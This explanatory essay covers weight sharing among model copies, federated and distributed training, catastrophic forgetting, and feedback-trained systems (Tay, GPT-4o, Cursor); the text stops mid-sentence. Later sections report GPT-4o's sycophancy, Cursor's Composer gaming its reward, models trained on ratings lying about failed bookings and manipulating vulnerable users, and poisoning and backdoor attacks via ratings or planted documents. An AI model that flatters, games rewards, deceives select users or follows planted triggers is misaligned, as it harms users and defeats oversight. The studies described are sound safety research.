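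## How much copies could learn by sharing their weights

Nobody knows how to combine what a thousand copies of an uploaded engineer learn in a year. Copies of an artificial neural network are easier to combine because they have the same layout. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, sees this as a large advantage of machines over people and a reason to worry about them. Engineers have used the mechanism he describes for years, but it is much less certain how much a machine could learn this way from its users.

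### Hinton's argument

The abstract of Hinton's 2023 lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* describes thousands of identical digital agents that study thousands of different datasets and share what they have learned by averaging their weight changes. People can't do this because no two brains have the same connections, so a teacher has to put knowledge into sentences. In a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about 100 bits and that people exchange perhaps 10 bits a second. He said copies of a network with a trillion weights could exchange trillions of bits a second, which makes them "billions of times better than us at sharing information". But the abstract of a lecture he gave two weeks earlier, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, gives the figure as "millions of times".

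The larger figure is about right as a comparison of speeds. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A network link that carries 100 gigabits a second can deliver them in 160 seconds, while two people talking at 10 bits a second would need about 50,000 years to exchange as much. When many copies take part, each has to send its changes and then receive the combined result, which roughly doubles the time.

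Hinton adds that this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. Developers do train models this way. Before releasing a model, a developer runs many copies of it, gives each a different batch of text, and combines their changes after every step. But the weights ordinarily stay fixed after release, so this explains only how a model could read so much of the internet, not whether its instances could learn from millions of users in the same way.

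### Averaging two copies

The rule for N copies is

new weights = old weights + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) / N.

Suppose two copies start the day with the same three weights, A, B and C. One copy answers questions about cookery and the other answers questions about plumbing. Each adjusts its weights to suit its own work, and in the evening the system combines them:

| Weight | Old value | Cookery copy's change | Plumbing copy's change | Average change | New value |
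|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | 2.5 |
| B | −1.0 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

Weight A follows Hinton's example of a little learning, in which one neuron gives 2.5 "votes" instead of 2.4 for whether another should turn on. Only the cookery copy had changed this weight, so both copies end up with half of that change. The two changes to B cancel out, so what each copy had learned there is lost. Both copies had lowered C, so most of what they learned there survives.

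The more copies there are, the more averaging weakens a lesson that only one of them has learned. Among 1,000 copies, the cookery copy's change of 0.2 would become 0.0002. The system could add the changes instead, but if every copy had lowered C by 0.3, adding would lower it by 300 instead of 0.3. In an interview excerpt, CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton calls the averaging "very democratic". That is a fair description, and it means that 999 copies that never needed a rare and useful piece of knowledge can outvote the one that has it.

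A dishonest participant can outweigh the others by exaggerating its change. If one of the 1,000 copies reports a change of 200 instead of 0.2, its report alone raises the average by 0.2. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker who took part in a single round could use this method to plant a hidden behaviour in a shared model. A server can shrink any change that is too large, but some systems protect privacy by sending the server only the total, so it can't inspect individual changes.

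### Phone keyboards

Phone keyboards can learn through a version of the rule called federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017. Each phone trains for several steps before sending its changes, and the server gives more weight to phones with more data. This took 10 to 100 times fewer exchanges than combining the changes after every step.

McMahan's team also tested when averaging weights works. They trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on different examples, and averaged their weights. The averaged network did better than either original when both had started from the same weights, but did poorly when they had started from different random weights.

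The likely reason is that a network can arrange the same knowledge in many ways. Suppose one network's first unit responds to cats and its second to dogs, while another network has them in the opposite order. Both work well, but averaging their weights produces a network whose two units each respond weakly to both animals, so it can't distinguish cats from dogs.

In 2018 Andrew Hard and colleagues described how Google had used federated averaging to train the next-word model in its phone keyboard. The model had 1.4 million weights. About 1.5 million phones processed 600 million sentences over four or five days to train it. In one test the model's first suggestion was right 16.4 percent of the time, compared with 16.5 percent for the same kind of model trained on Google's servers and 13.0 percent for the older method it was meant to replace.

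This is good evidence that very many copies can learn together without anyone collecting the sentences. But training on the phones worked no better than training on a server that held all the text, so Google gained mainly privacy from sharing weights. The keyboard model is also about 700,000 times smaller than the trillion-weight network in Hinton's example, and it was trained for only one task.

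### Training at distant sites

Language models are too big for phones to train, but the same idea can link a few data centres. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) puts a copy of a language model at each of several "workers", groups of machines that may be far apart. Each copy trains on its own share of the text for 500 steps before the workers average their changes. Plain averaging performed poorly. The best version added momentum, so each update also continued partly in the direction of the previous ones.

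The main test used a model with 150 million weights. After 24,000 steps of ordinary training, the team continued training it in several ways and compared the results by perplexity, a measure of the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next word or word fragment. A perplexity of 15 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 15 equally likely options, so lower is better.

| How training continued | Text read | Time | Perplexity |
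|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight times the batch, combined at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, combined every 500 steps | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

Eight copies did slightly better than the usual method while communicating 500 times less. The final result was also about the same whether the team split the text among the copies at random or sorted it by topic so that each copy saw a different mixture. Both findings support Hinton. But the last row shows that a single copy reading the same amount of text in sequence learned more from it than eight copies did in parallel.

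Communicating less often did a little harm. Perplexity was 2.9 percent higher when the workers combined their changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50.

Later work has made the method more practical. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) lets the workers keep training while they exchange their changes, and sends the weights in portions to avoid peaks in traffic. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) finds that the method remains dependable as models grow. The company Prime Intellect published its own version, OpenDiLoCo, in 2024 and used it to train a model with about a billion weights at sites in three countries.

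Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion words and word fragments in late 2024. The training ran on up to 14 groups of GPUs at a time, spread over three continents. Thirty organisations and individuals lent the machines, which could join or leave during training. The sites combined their changes every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, so they needed about 400 times less communication than standard training. Prime Intellect called the performance comparable, but it compared the model with other developers' models, not with an identical one trained in a single data centre, so nobody knows exactly how much quality was lost by spreading out the training.

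The company's later models moved away from Hinton's picture. To train INTELLECT-2 in 2025, volunteers' machines attempted maths and programming problems and sent their attempts to a central group of machines, which used them to adjust the model's 32 billion weights. This pooled the machines' experience without averaging their weights. Later that year, the company trained INTELLECT-3, which had 106 billion weights, on 512 GPUs in one cluster. Training over long distances evidently works, but a company that can get enough chips in one building still has good reasons to train there.

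### How much knowledge is in two terabytes

Hinton's "billions of times" compares how much data two channels can carry, which is a poor measure of how much is learned. When DiLoCo's workers cut their communication by 99.8 percent, the model came out slightly better. If traffic were a good measure of learning, the model should have been much worse.

Suppose an instance spends an hour with a user and they exchange 10,000 words, which is about 60 kilobytes of plain text, or half a million bits. The instance then sends all trillion of its adjusted weights to the other copies, a total of 16 trillion bits. That is more than 30 million bits for every bit of conversation, but the instance can't have learned more from the user than the conversation contained.

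The transcripts are much easier to send. The same 100-gigabit link could carry a million such conversations, or 60 gigabytes, in about five seconds, which is less time than it needs for one copy's weights. A company that is allowed to keep its users' conversations may find it simpler to collect the text, train one model on it and send the new weights to every instance. Weight sharing makes more sense when the data is private or the training is too much for one site.

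Machines still have the advantage Hinton describes. No person could read a million transcripts, and a person who did would have to teach everyone else from the beginning. Once a model has learned a skill, its developer can copy the weights any number of times. But this advantage comes from copying, and it would be nearly as large if the copies never averaged anything.

### A million hours

If a million people each use a system for an hour, it gets a million hours of experience. That is about 114 years without a break, or 500 working years of 2,000 hours each. These totals are less impressive given what the hours contain.

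Many of the copies' hours of experience are repetitive. Thousands of people will ask for help with the same spreadsheet formula, and the system learns little after the first few requests. The hours are also spent on separate cases. A doctor with 40 years of experience has seen what happened to patients months after treating them, whereas copies that spend one hour with each of a million patients may never find out whether their advice worked.

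Large numbers help most with rare events. Suppose a certain dangerous combination of symptoms comes up once in every 100,000 hours of work. The chance that it appears at least once in n hours is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

The chance of meeting the combination is about 1 percent in 1,000 hours and over 99.99 percent in a million hours. A million copies would probably meet it about ten times in their first hour, although most human doctors would never see it. Averaging works worst for these rare lessons because it would divide the changes from those ten copies by a million. A developer would need to find the ten cases and give them extra weight in training, and a person or a program would have to recognise that they mattered.

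More copies also do less and less to speed up training. Developers call the number of examples a model studies before each change to its weights the batch size. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave an approximate rule for how the number of steps, S, depends on the batch size, B:

S = S_min × (1 + B_c / B).

S_min is the smallest number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and B_c is the critical batch size, which differs between tasks. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. At ten times that size it takes 1.1 times the minimum, and at a hundred times that size it takes 1.01 times the minimum. Going from ten to a hundred therefore uses about nine times as much data to save 8 percent of the steps.

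This rule assumes that the copies combine their changes at every step, so it doesn't apply exactly to DiLoCo, but Douillard and colleagues saw a similar pattern. With the text sorted by topic, perplexity fell from 16.23 with one copy to 15.02 with eight and 14.96 with 64, so eight copies achieved 95 percent of the improvement that 64 did. The model had only 150 million weights and may have had little room left to learn, so a larger one might have made better use of 64 copies. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect a thousand copies to learn a thousand times as much as one.

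### Catastrophic forgetting

A system that learned from its users every day would also have to remember what it knew before. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues) defines continual learning as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. Neural networks are particularly bad at retaining knowledge. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that involved adding one, and then on sums that involved adding two. As it learned the new sums, it rapidly lost the ability to do the old ones.

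Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. It happens because the same weights support many abilities. Training on plumbing adjusts the weights to improve performance on that subject, but the plumbing examples contain no information about which weights are also needed for French grammar.

Sharing weights could reduce forgetting or make it worse. If one copy in a thousand studies plumbing while the rest do other work, averaging their weights will probably preserve the model's knowledge of French, though partly by diluting what that copy learned about plumbing. But if all the copies get the same new kind of work in the same week, they may all forget the same things, and every user would notice at once.

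The oldest remedy for forgetting is replay, which mixes examples of earlier material into the new training. It works fairly well, but the developer has to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Other methods limit which weights can change. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues tested a model with a large set of memory slots. For each new fact, they changed only the slots that the model used much more for that fact than for ordinary text. After the model learned the new facts, its score on general-knowledge questions fell by 11 percent. The score fell by 89 percent with ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights, and by 71 percent with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights.

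The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In September 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues compared training a model to imitate worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and learns from their scores. For the same performance on a new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting, apparently because it changed the model's original behaviour less. In January 2026, Shenfeld and a different group of colleagues reported a method in which a model that has been shown a worked example acts as its own teacher. With this method, a single model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

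Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, goes further. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by Sequoia Capital, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm that regularly resets a few of a network's least useful units. The 2024 *Nature* paper that presented the algorithm dealt mainly with a different problem, in which networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton may be right, but his claim about forgetting needs separate evidence. The recent results are promising, but they involve a few skills or a set of facts, far less than daily lessons from millions of people.

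### One model in every job

In a November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagined instances of one model working throughout the economy. Each would learn its job as a person does, and the model would combine what they learned. Patel argued that the model would then "functionally" become a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, even if nobody improved its software, because it could do every job and people can't merge their minds.

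Sutskever agreed with part of this. He thinks of a superintelligence as a mind that can learn any job, like a very bright 15-year-old, rather than one that already knows them all. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, is "5 to 20" years away. But when Patel asked whether putting such systems to work everywhere would cause an intelligence explosion, Sutskever predicted only very rapid economic growth, and said it was hard to know how rapid.

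Patel believes that the lessons have to go into the weights. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he imagines a line of music students who have never touched a saxophone. Each one tries to play, writes notes for the next and leaves. He argues that no student will play well at the first attempt, however good the notes become. This is a sensible objection to relying on a shared store for every skill, but written instructions are often enough for plenty of office work, such as filing an expense claim.

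He has also made some of the best arguments against a sudden explosion. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years and to arrive in stages, with competitors copying each advance. He also expected diminishing returns from adding instances. The first 1,000 instances working as consultants would each learn a great deal, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. He suggested that the benefit might follow a power law in the number of instances. He gave no exponent, but if errors followed a power law with an exponent of −0.1, a thousand times as many instances would only halve them.

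A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that this depends on the job. Consultants may see the same problems repeatedly, but in scientific research or physical work even the billionth copy might come across something new. That seems right, so pooling could be most useful in jobs where mistakes and discoveries are rare and varied. However, plain averaging would also do the most to dilute a single copy's findings in those jobs.

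Sutskever had a different objection. He said there would "definitely be diminishing returns" from making many copies of himself, because research needs people who think differently. Averaging makes this worse because it removes the differences between copies each time it combines them. He also doubted that one company's model would learn every job. He thought companies would specialise, because becoming excellent at, say, litigation takes a large investment that a rival may not want to repeat. Patel pointed out that a company with the first human-like learner could assign an instance to each job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said his strong intuition was that it wouldn't happen.

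Other critics question how much depends on continual learning. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called the lack of it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that language models could transform the economy without it, because people would find ways to build around what the models can already do. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site argued that for many useful tasks, something other than learning on the job holds AI back. Neither reply shows that pooling wouldn't work. But if they are right, AI could become very powerful while its weights stay fixed between releases, and anyone watching only for continual learning would miss this.

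Patel's essay of December 2025 also describes an alternative to averaging, which he credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would work separately, then pass what they had learned to a "hive mind" model through distillation, in which one network trains to imitate the outputs of others. The agents' weights could drift apart without causing the problem in the cats and dogs example, because distillation doesn't require them to match. But distillation gives up the direct exchange of weights on which Hinton's comparison rests. The central model would learn from what the agents produce, as a pupil learns from a teacher, though with far more examples.

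By August 2026 Patel expected the leading company to benefit more from its lead than he had thought the previous December, because more users would mean more lessons and a better model. He also asked how a developer would stop users from planting backdoors, or hidden instructions, in a model that learned from all of them. He acknowledged that combining many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one user's set, but predicted that developers would solve this "in due time". The largest public tests of such combining so far involve a keyboard that learned to predict the next word and language models trained on different parts of the same kind of text. A model that pooled the work of a nurse, a plumber and a tax adviser would have to combine lessons that have much less in common.

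## Systems trained on their users' reactions: Tay, GPT-4o and Cursor

Companies already let large numbers of users change how a model behaves, mostly by collecting their reactions in one place and training a single model on them rather than by averaging the weights of many copies. Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong within a day of its release in 2016. In 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has used programmers' reactions to release new versions of its models several times a day. Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies that built them.

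### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported on launch day that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

As far as outsiders can tell, Tay replied to users' messages in public and kept a record of each exchange, and those records affected what it said later, to the same user and perhaps to others. Microsoft's public explanation doesn't describe how, so it is unclear whether the program's weights changed or it just reused phrases from earlier messages.

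Within hours, Tay was parroting offensive remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The remarks it produced itself are more worrying, because a program can repeat an insult on cue without having learned anything. Motherboard described Tay as denying the Holocaust and praising Hitler in less than 24 hours. Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. If it posted them all in a day, it averaged more than one a second, far too many for a person to check before they appeared.

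Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised two days after the launch in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He said the company had built filters, run user studies with different groups and stress-tested Tay. It then put Tay on Twitter because it expected more interaction to improve the program. Instead, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft had overlooked. Lee took full responsibility but didn't say what the vulnerability was. A spokesperson told eWeek only that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills". The word "attack" slightly overstates what happened, since the users seem to have talked to Tay as Microsoft had invited everyone to do.

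Goertzel had expected pranksters to do no lasting harm to his talking parrots, because even pranksters would reward good English. The pranksters who targeted Tay got readable English full of insults. Goertzel's argument also doesn't account for pranksters who work together. Tay isn't a perfect test, because the parrots would have learned from praise and nobody outside Microsoft knows whether Tay did. Microsoft also withdrew Tay too quickly for politer users to correct it. But a company can't keep a bot online for a month while it praises Hitler to see whether users improve it.

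Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay. Its similar chatbot XiaoIce, launched in China in 2014, had about 40 million users when Tay launched, and Motherboard reported that it had never been abused in the same way. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that some press coverage called XiaoIce the "nicer" of the two. The bots had different users, different platforms and probably different software, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered, but it does show that a system's good record with one group of users is weak evidence of how it will behave with another.

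### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

ChatGPT's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so users can't corrupt it for everyone just by talking to it. They can rate its answers, though, and OpenAI trains on the ratings. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version praised people and agreed with them far too readily.

OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and describes how the training works. The loop has four steps:

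1. A user reads an answer and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. OpenAI uses the collected ratings to make a reward signal, a score for new answers.
3. In training, the model writes answers to many prompts. The system scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users would like it, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
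4. OpenAI combines the result with other changes, tests the new model and releases it to everyone.

This loop is slow. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind since May 2024, so a rating might not affect other users for months.

The relative weight of the signals matters a great deal. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the training system compares a frank answer with a flattering one. With some made-up scores, the totals might look like this:

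| Answer | Quality | User approval | Total if approval counts for 0.2 | Total if approval counts for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.68 | 1.4 |

Training favours the frank answer when the weight on approval is below 0.6. Above that, it favours flattery, even though nobody has changed the quality scores or told the model to flatter. A developer who raised the weight gradually might see little difference until it passed 0.6.

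OpenAI hasn't published the actual weights of its reward signals, but its explanation has the same form. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It called this an early assessment, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause. In its earlier account, OpenAI also described user ratings as part of its normal training, which suggests that the problem was how much weight they got.

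Some results were worse than embarrassing. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which it supplied.

### The checks that missed it

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's automatic tests of skills and behaviour. The company's safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

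OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The group seemed to like the new version, but the measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of reaction that the update had added to training. A model that training has pushed towards pleasing users should do well on such a test even if its answers are no better, so the result was weak evidence that they had improved.

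The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model and said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". The mistake was harder to see beforehand, because testers probably feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine.

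The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the flattery without retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version. It did this over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI said 500 million people used the service each week.

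The rollback was easier than retraining because OpenAI still had the old weights and knew which update had caused the problem. The rollback couldn't undo what people had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and the A/B tests look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. These changes are sensible, and the first matters most because it would have given the uneasy testers some power. OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when people come to regret bad advice, but not when they stay happy with flattery for years, as some people do.

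### Cursor's new model every two hours

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, suggests what might come next as a programmer types. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the company said the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect users' reactions to it for the next round of training. At 400 million requests a day, that is 25 to 33 million requests per version.

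These reactions are simple enough to turn into a number. In a simplified example, Jain gives the model 0.75 points for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 percent chance has an average reward of -0.15. The model therefore gets the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether the model could then suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

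The training method, called a policy gradient, adjusts the weights in the direction

average of [∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)].

Here s is the state of the programmer's code, a is what the model did, π is the probability the model gave to doing it, and R is the reward. The symbol ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights to make that action more likely. Training moves the weights in this direction when the programmer accepts a suggestion and in the opposite direction when the programmer rejects it. The formula is accurate only if the actions came from the model being trained. Once the weights have changed, the old reactions are to a different model's suggestions, which is why Cursor releases new versions so often.

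According to Jain, the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the gain came from showing them fewer bad ones. That helps programmers concentrate, but it isn't evidence that the model had become better at programming.

A company can avoid annoying suggestions without retraining the main model. Jain describes a 2022 analysis that found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate program to score each situation on 11 features. If the score was below 15 percent, Copilot showed nothing. A filter like this probably makes cruder choices than a retrained model, but an engineer can read its 11 inputs and remove it without changing the main model's weights.

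### An agent that learns by lunchtime

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits whole files and runs commands. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle of about five hours:

1. Programmers use the current version. The editor records what they do with its work, such as keeping an edit or sending an annoyed reply.
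2. Cursor collects billions of words and word fragments from these sessions and turns the reactions into rewards.
3. The training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through automatic tests to check that it hasn't got noticeably worse.
5. If it passes, programmers receive it, and the cycle starts again.

A user who corrects Composer in the morning could therefore help change the version that another user gets that afternoon. Feedback usually came within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit.

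The company compared versions in an A/B test. Composer's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and delays fell by 10.3 percent. These are Cursor's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. The quality gains are small, but a company that repeated them every few weeks would soon have a much better product.

Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without helping anyone. One was to write invalid tool calls. The agent works by calling tools, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally threw out any training example that contained an invalid call. On a task that Composer was likely to fail, a real attempt would usually earn a negative reward, while an invalid call earned none. Training made real attempts less likely, so invalid calls became more common. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

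The other trick was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so asking let it avoid a penalty. This was harder to spot because good programmers also ask questions when instructions are vague. But nothing in the reward ever made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses that contained edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab could also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, which earned 0. Cursor intended this because showing nothing is often the best thing a completion tool can do, but an agent that avoids every hard edit is useless.

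Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, but real programmers trying to get something done will complain, so each trick becomes a "bug report" on the reward. Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

This is partly convincing. Cursor did catch both tricks, and a programmer often learns within minutes that code doesn't run. But Cursor's later experience also suggests that synthetic tasks are no safer. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), the company said this led to more reward gaming, which it found with automated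 monitoring tools.

But ChatGPT's users were real too, and their ratings helped make the model worse. Programmers can judge answers better, mainly because they can test them before reacting. But they can't test everything quickly. An edit with a security hole may stay in the code for a year, and during that time it would count as an edit worth keeping.

Cursor expects longer delays before users react. As agents take on longer jobs, users may check on them only every few hours, so they will react less often, but to finished pieces of work. The company is also considering versions of Composer that learn from a single organisation. That would limit how far a bad lesson could spread, but fewer users' reactions would be available to counteract it.

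Companies can also use feedback less directly. AI Engineer (2026), in a summary of a conference talk, describes a process with two loops. In the outer loop, developers use feedback and A/B tests to choose evaluations and harder training problems. In the inner loop, they train the model on those problems. This takes longer, but a thumbs-up never becomes a reward by itself, and developers can ask why people liked something before the model learns to do more of it.

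### Learning whom to manipulate

GPT-4o flattered nearly everyone, so people noticed within days. A model that learned to treat only a few people badly could go unnoticed for much longer. Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed that training on ratings could produce such a model.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. After each round, they trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, continuing until the ratings stopped rising.

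In one setting, a user asks the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings to a model that admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users describe a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence, and reward encouragement, which the model learned to give. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

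Not all users reward bad advice, so the team repeated the second experiment with a minority who did and a majority who rewarded sensible answers. Even when the vulnerable users were only 2 percent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The arithmetic explains why so few were enough. The model's average reward is

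0.98 × (reward from most users) + 0.02 × (reward from the vulnerable few).

If 2 percent of users were vulnerable and the model had to treat everyone alike, a harmful answer would raise its average reward only if it gained more than 49 times as much from each vulnerable user as it lost from each of the others. But if the model can tell the two groups apart, it can please both, and any gain from the vulnerable users raises the average. A smaller minority gives the model fewer examples to learn from, but manipulating them still increases its reward. On a service with 500 million weekly users, 2 percent is ten million people.

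In the main version, the background information described the vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to identify. Williams and colleagues report that the effect doesn't depend on this clue. Real users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and many products now store it.

The obvious defences worked poorly. The team mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but this did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75 percent of the data. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking experiment the model stopped lying about bookings and more often steered people away from making them, for example with remarks about the weather in New York. Users would eventually discover that they had no ticket, but they might never realise that the model had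 talked them out of a trip to avoid a bad rating.

Standard tests missed much of this. Scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, they were no different from the original model's. Safety training improved the scores but left the harmful advice in place. OpenAI's new sycophancy tests should therefore be better at catching another model that flatters everyone than one that has learned to flatter only certain users. To catch the second kind, a tester would have to imitate the vulnerable users, which requires some idea of who they are.

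The model's written reasoning was not much more help. When the team prompted the model to reason before answering, its reasoning almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user, so a person checking for signs of malice would have found a lot of apparent concern instead.

All of these results came from simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the settings were unrealistic. The models were small by today's standards, although similar effects appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights. The team didn't test the method on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human evaluations became better at misleading real people, though with lower stakes. I would not read the 2 percent figure as a measurement of any commercial product, but it undermines the idea that a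 large majority of sensible users keeps a model honest.

### Votes from people who mean harm

The users in those experiments were vulnerable but honest. A malicious user can rate answers dishonestly. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons why many people thought this was a small risk: millions of other ratings should dilute one person's, ratings were supposed to change a model's tone and not its knowledge, and users can only rate what the model writes, so they can't introduce text of their own.

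Their experiments challenge all three. A user can word a request so that the model sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes a true one, and then rate only the false ones highly. The team reports that a few hundred such interactions can make a model repeat invented facts or fake financial news, or write insecure code, even for people who word their requests differently. To see how far ratings could change a model's knowledge, they also put false statements directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions, but its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, so someone checking only that score would have missed the problem.

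The main tests used models with 7 billion weights, and 10 percent of the 2,000 training examples were bad in the experiment with direct access. No single user supplies 10 percent of ChatGPT's ratings. The danger to a large service therefore depends on whether an attacker must corrupt a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples.

The best evidence that the number matters comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and hid 100, 250 or 500 bad documents in the training text. The documents taught the models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a model sees a particular trigger phrase, which in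 this case was producing gibberish.

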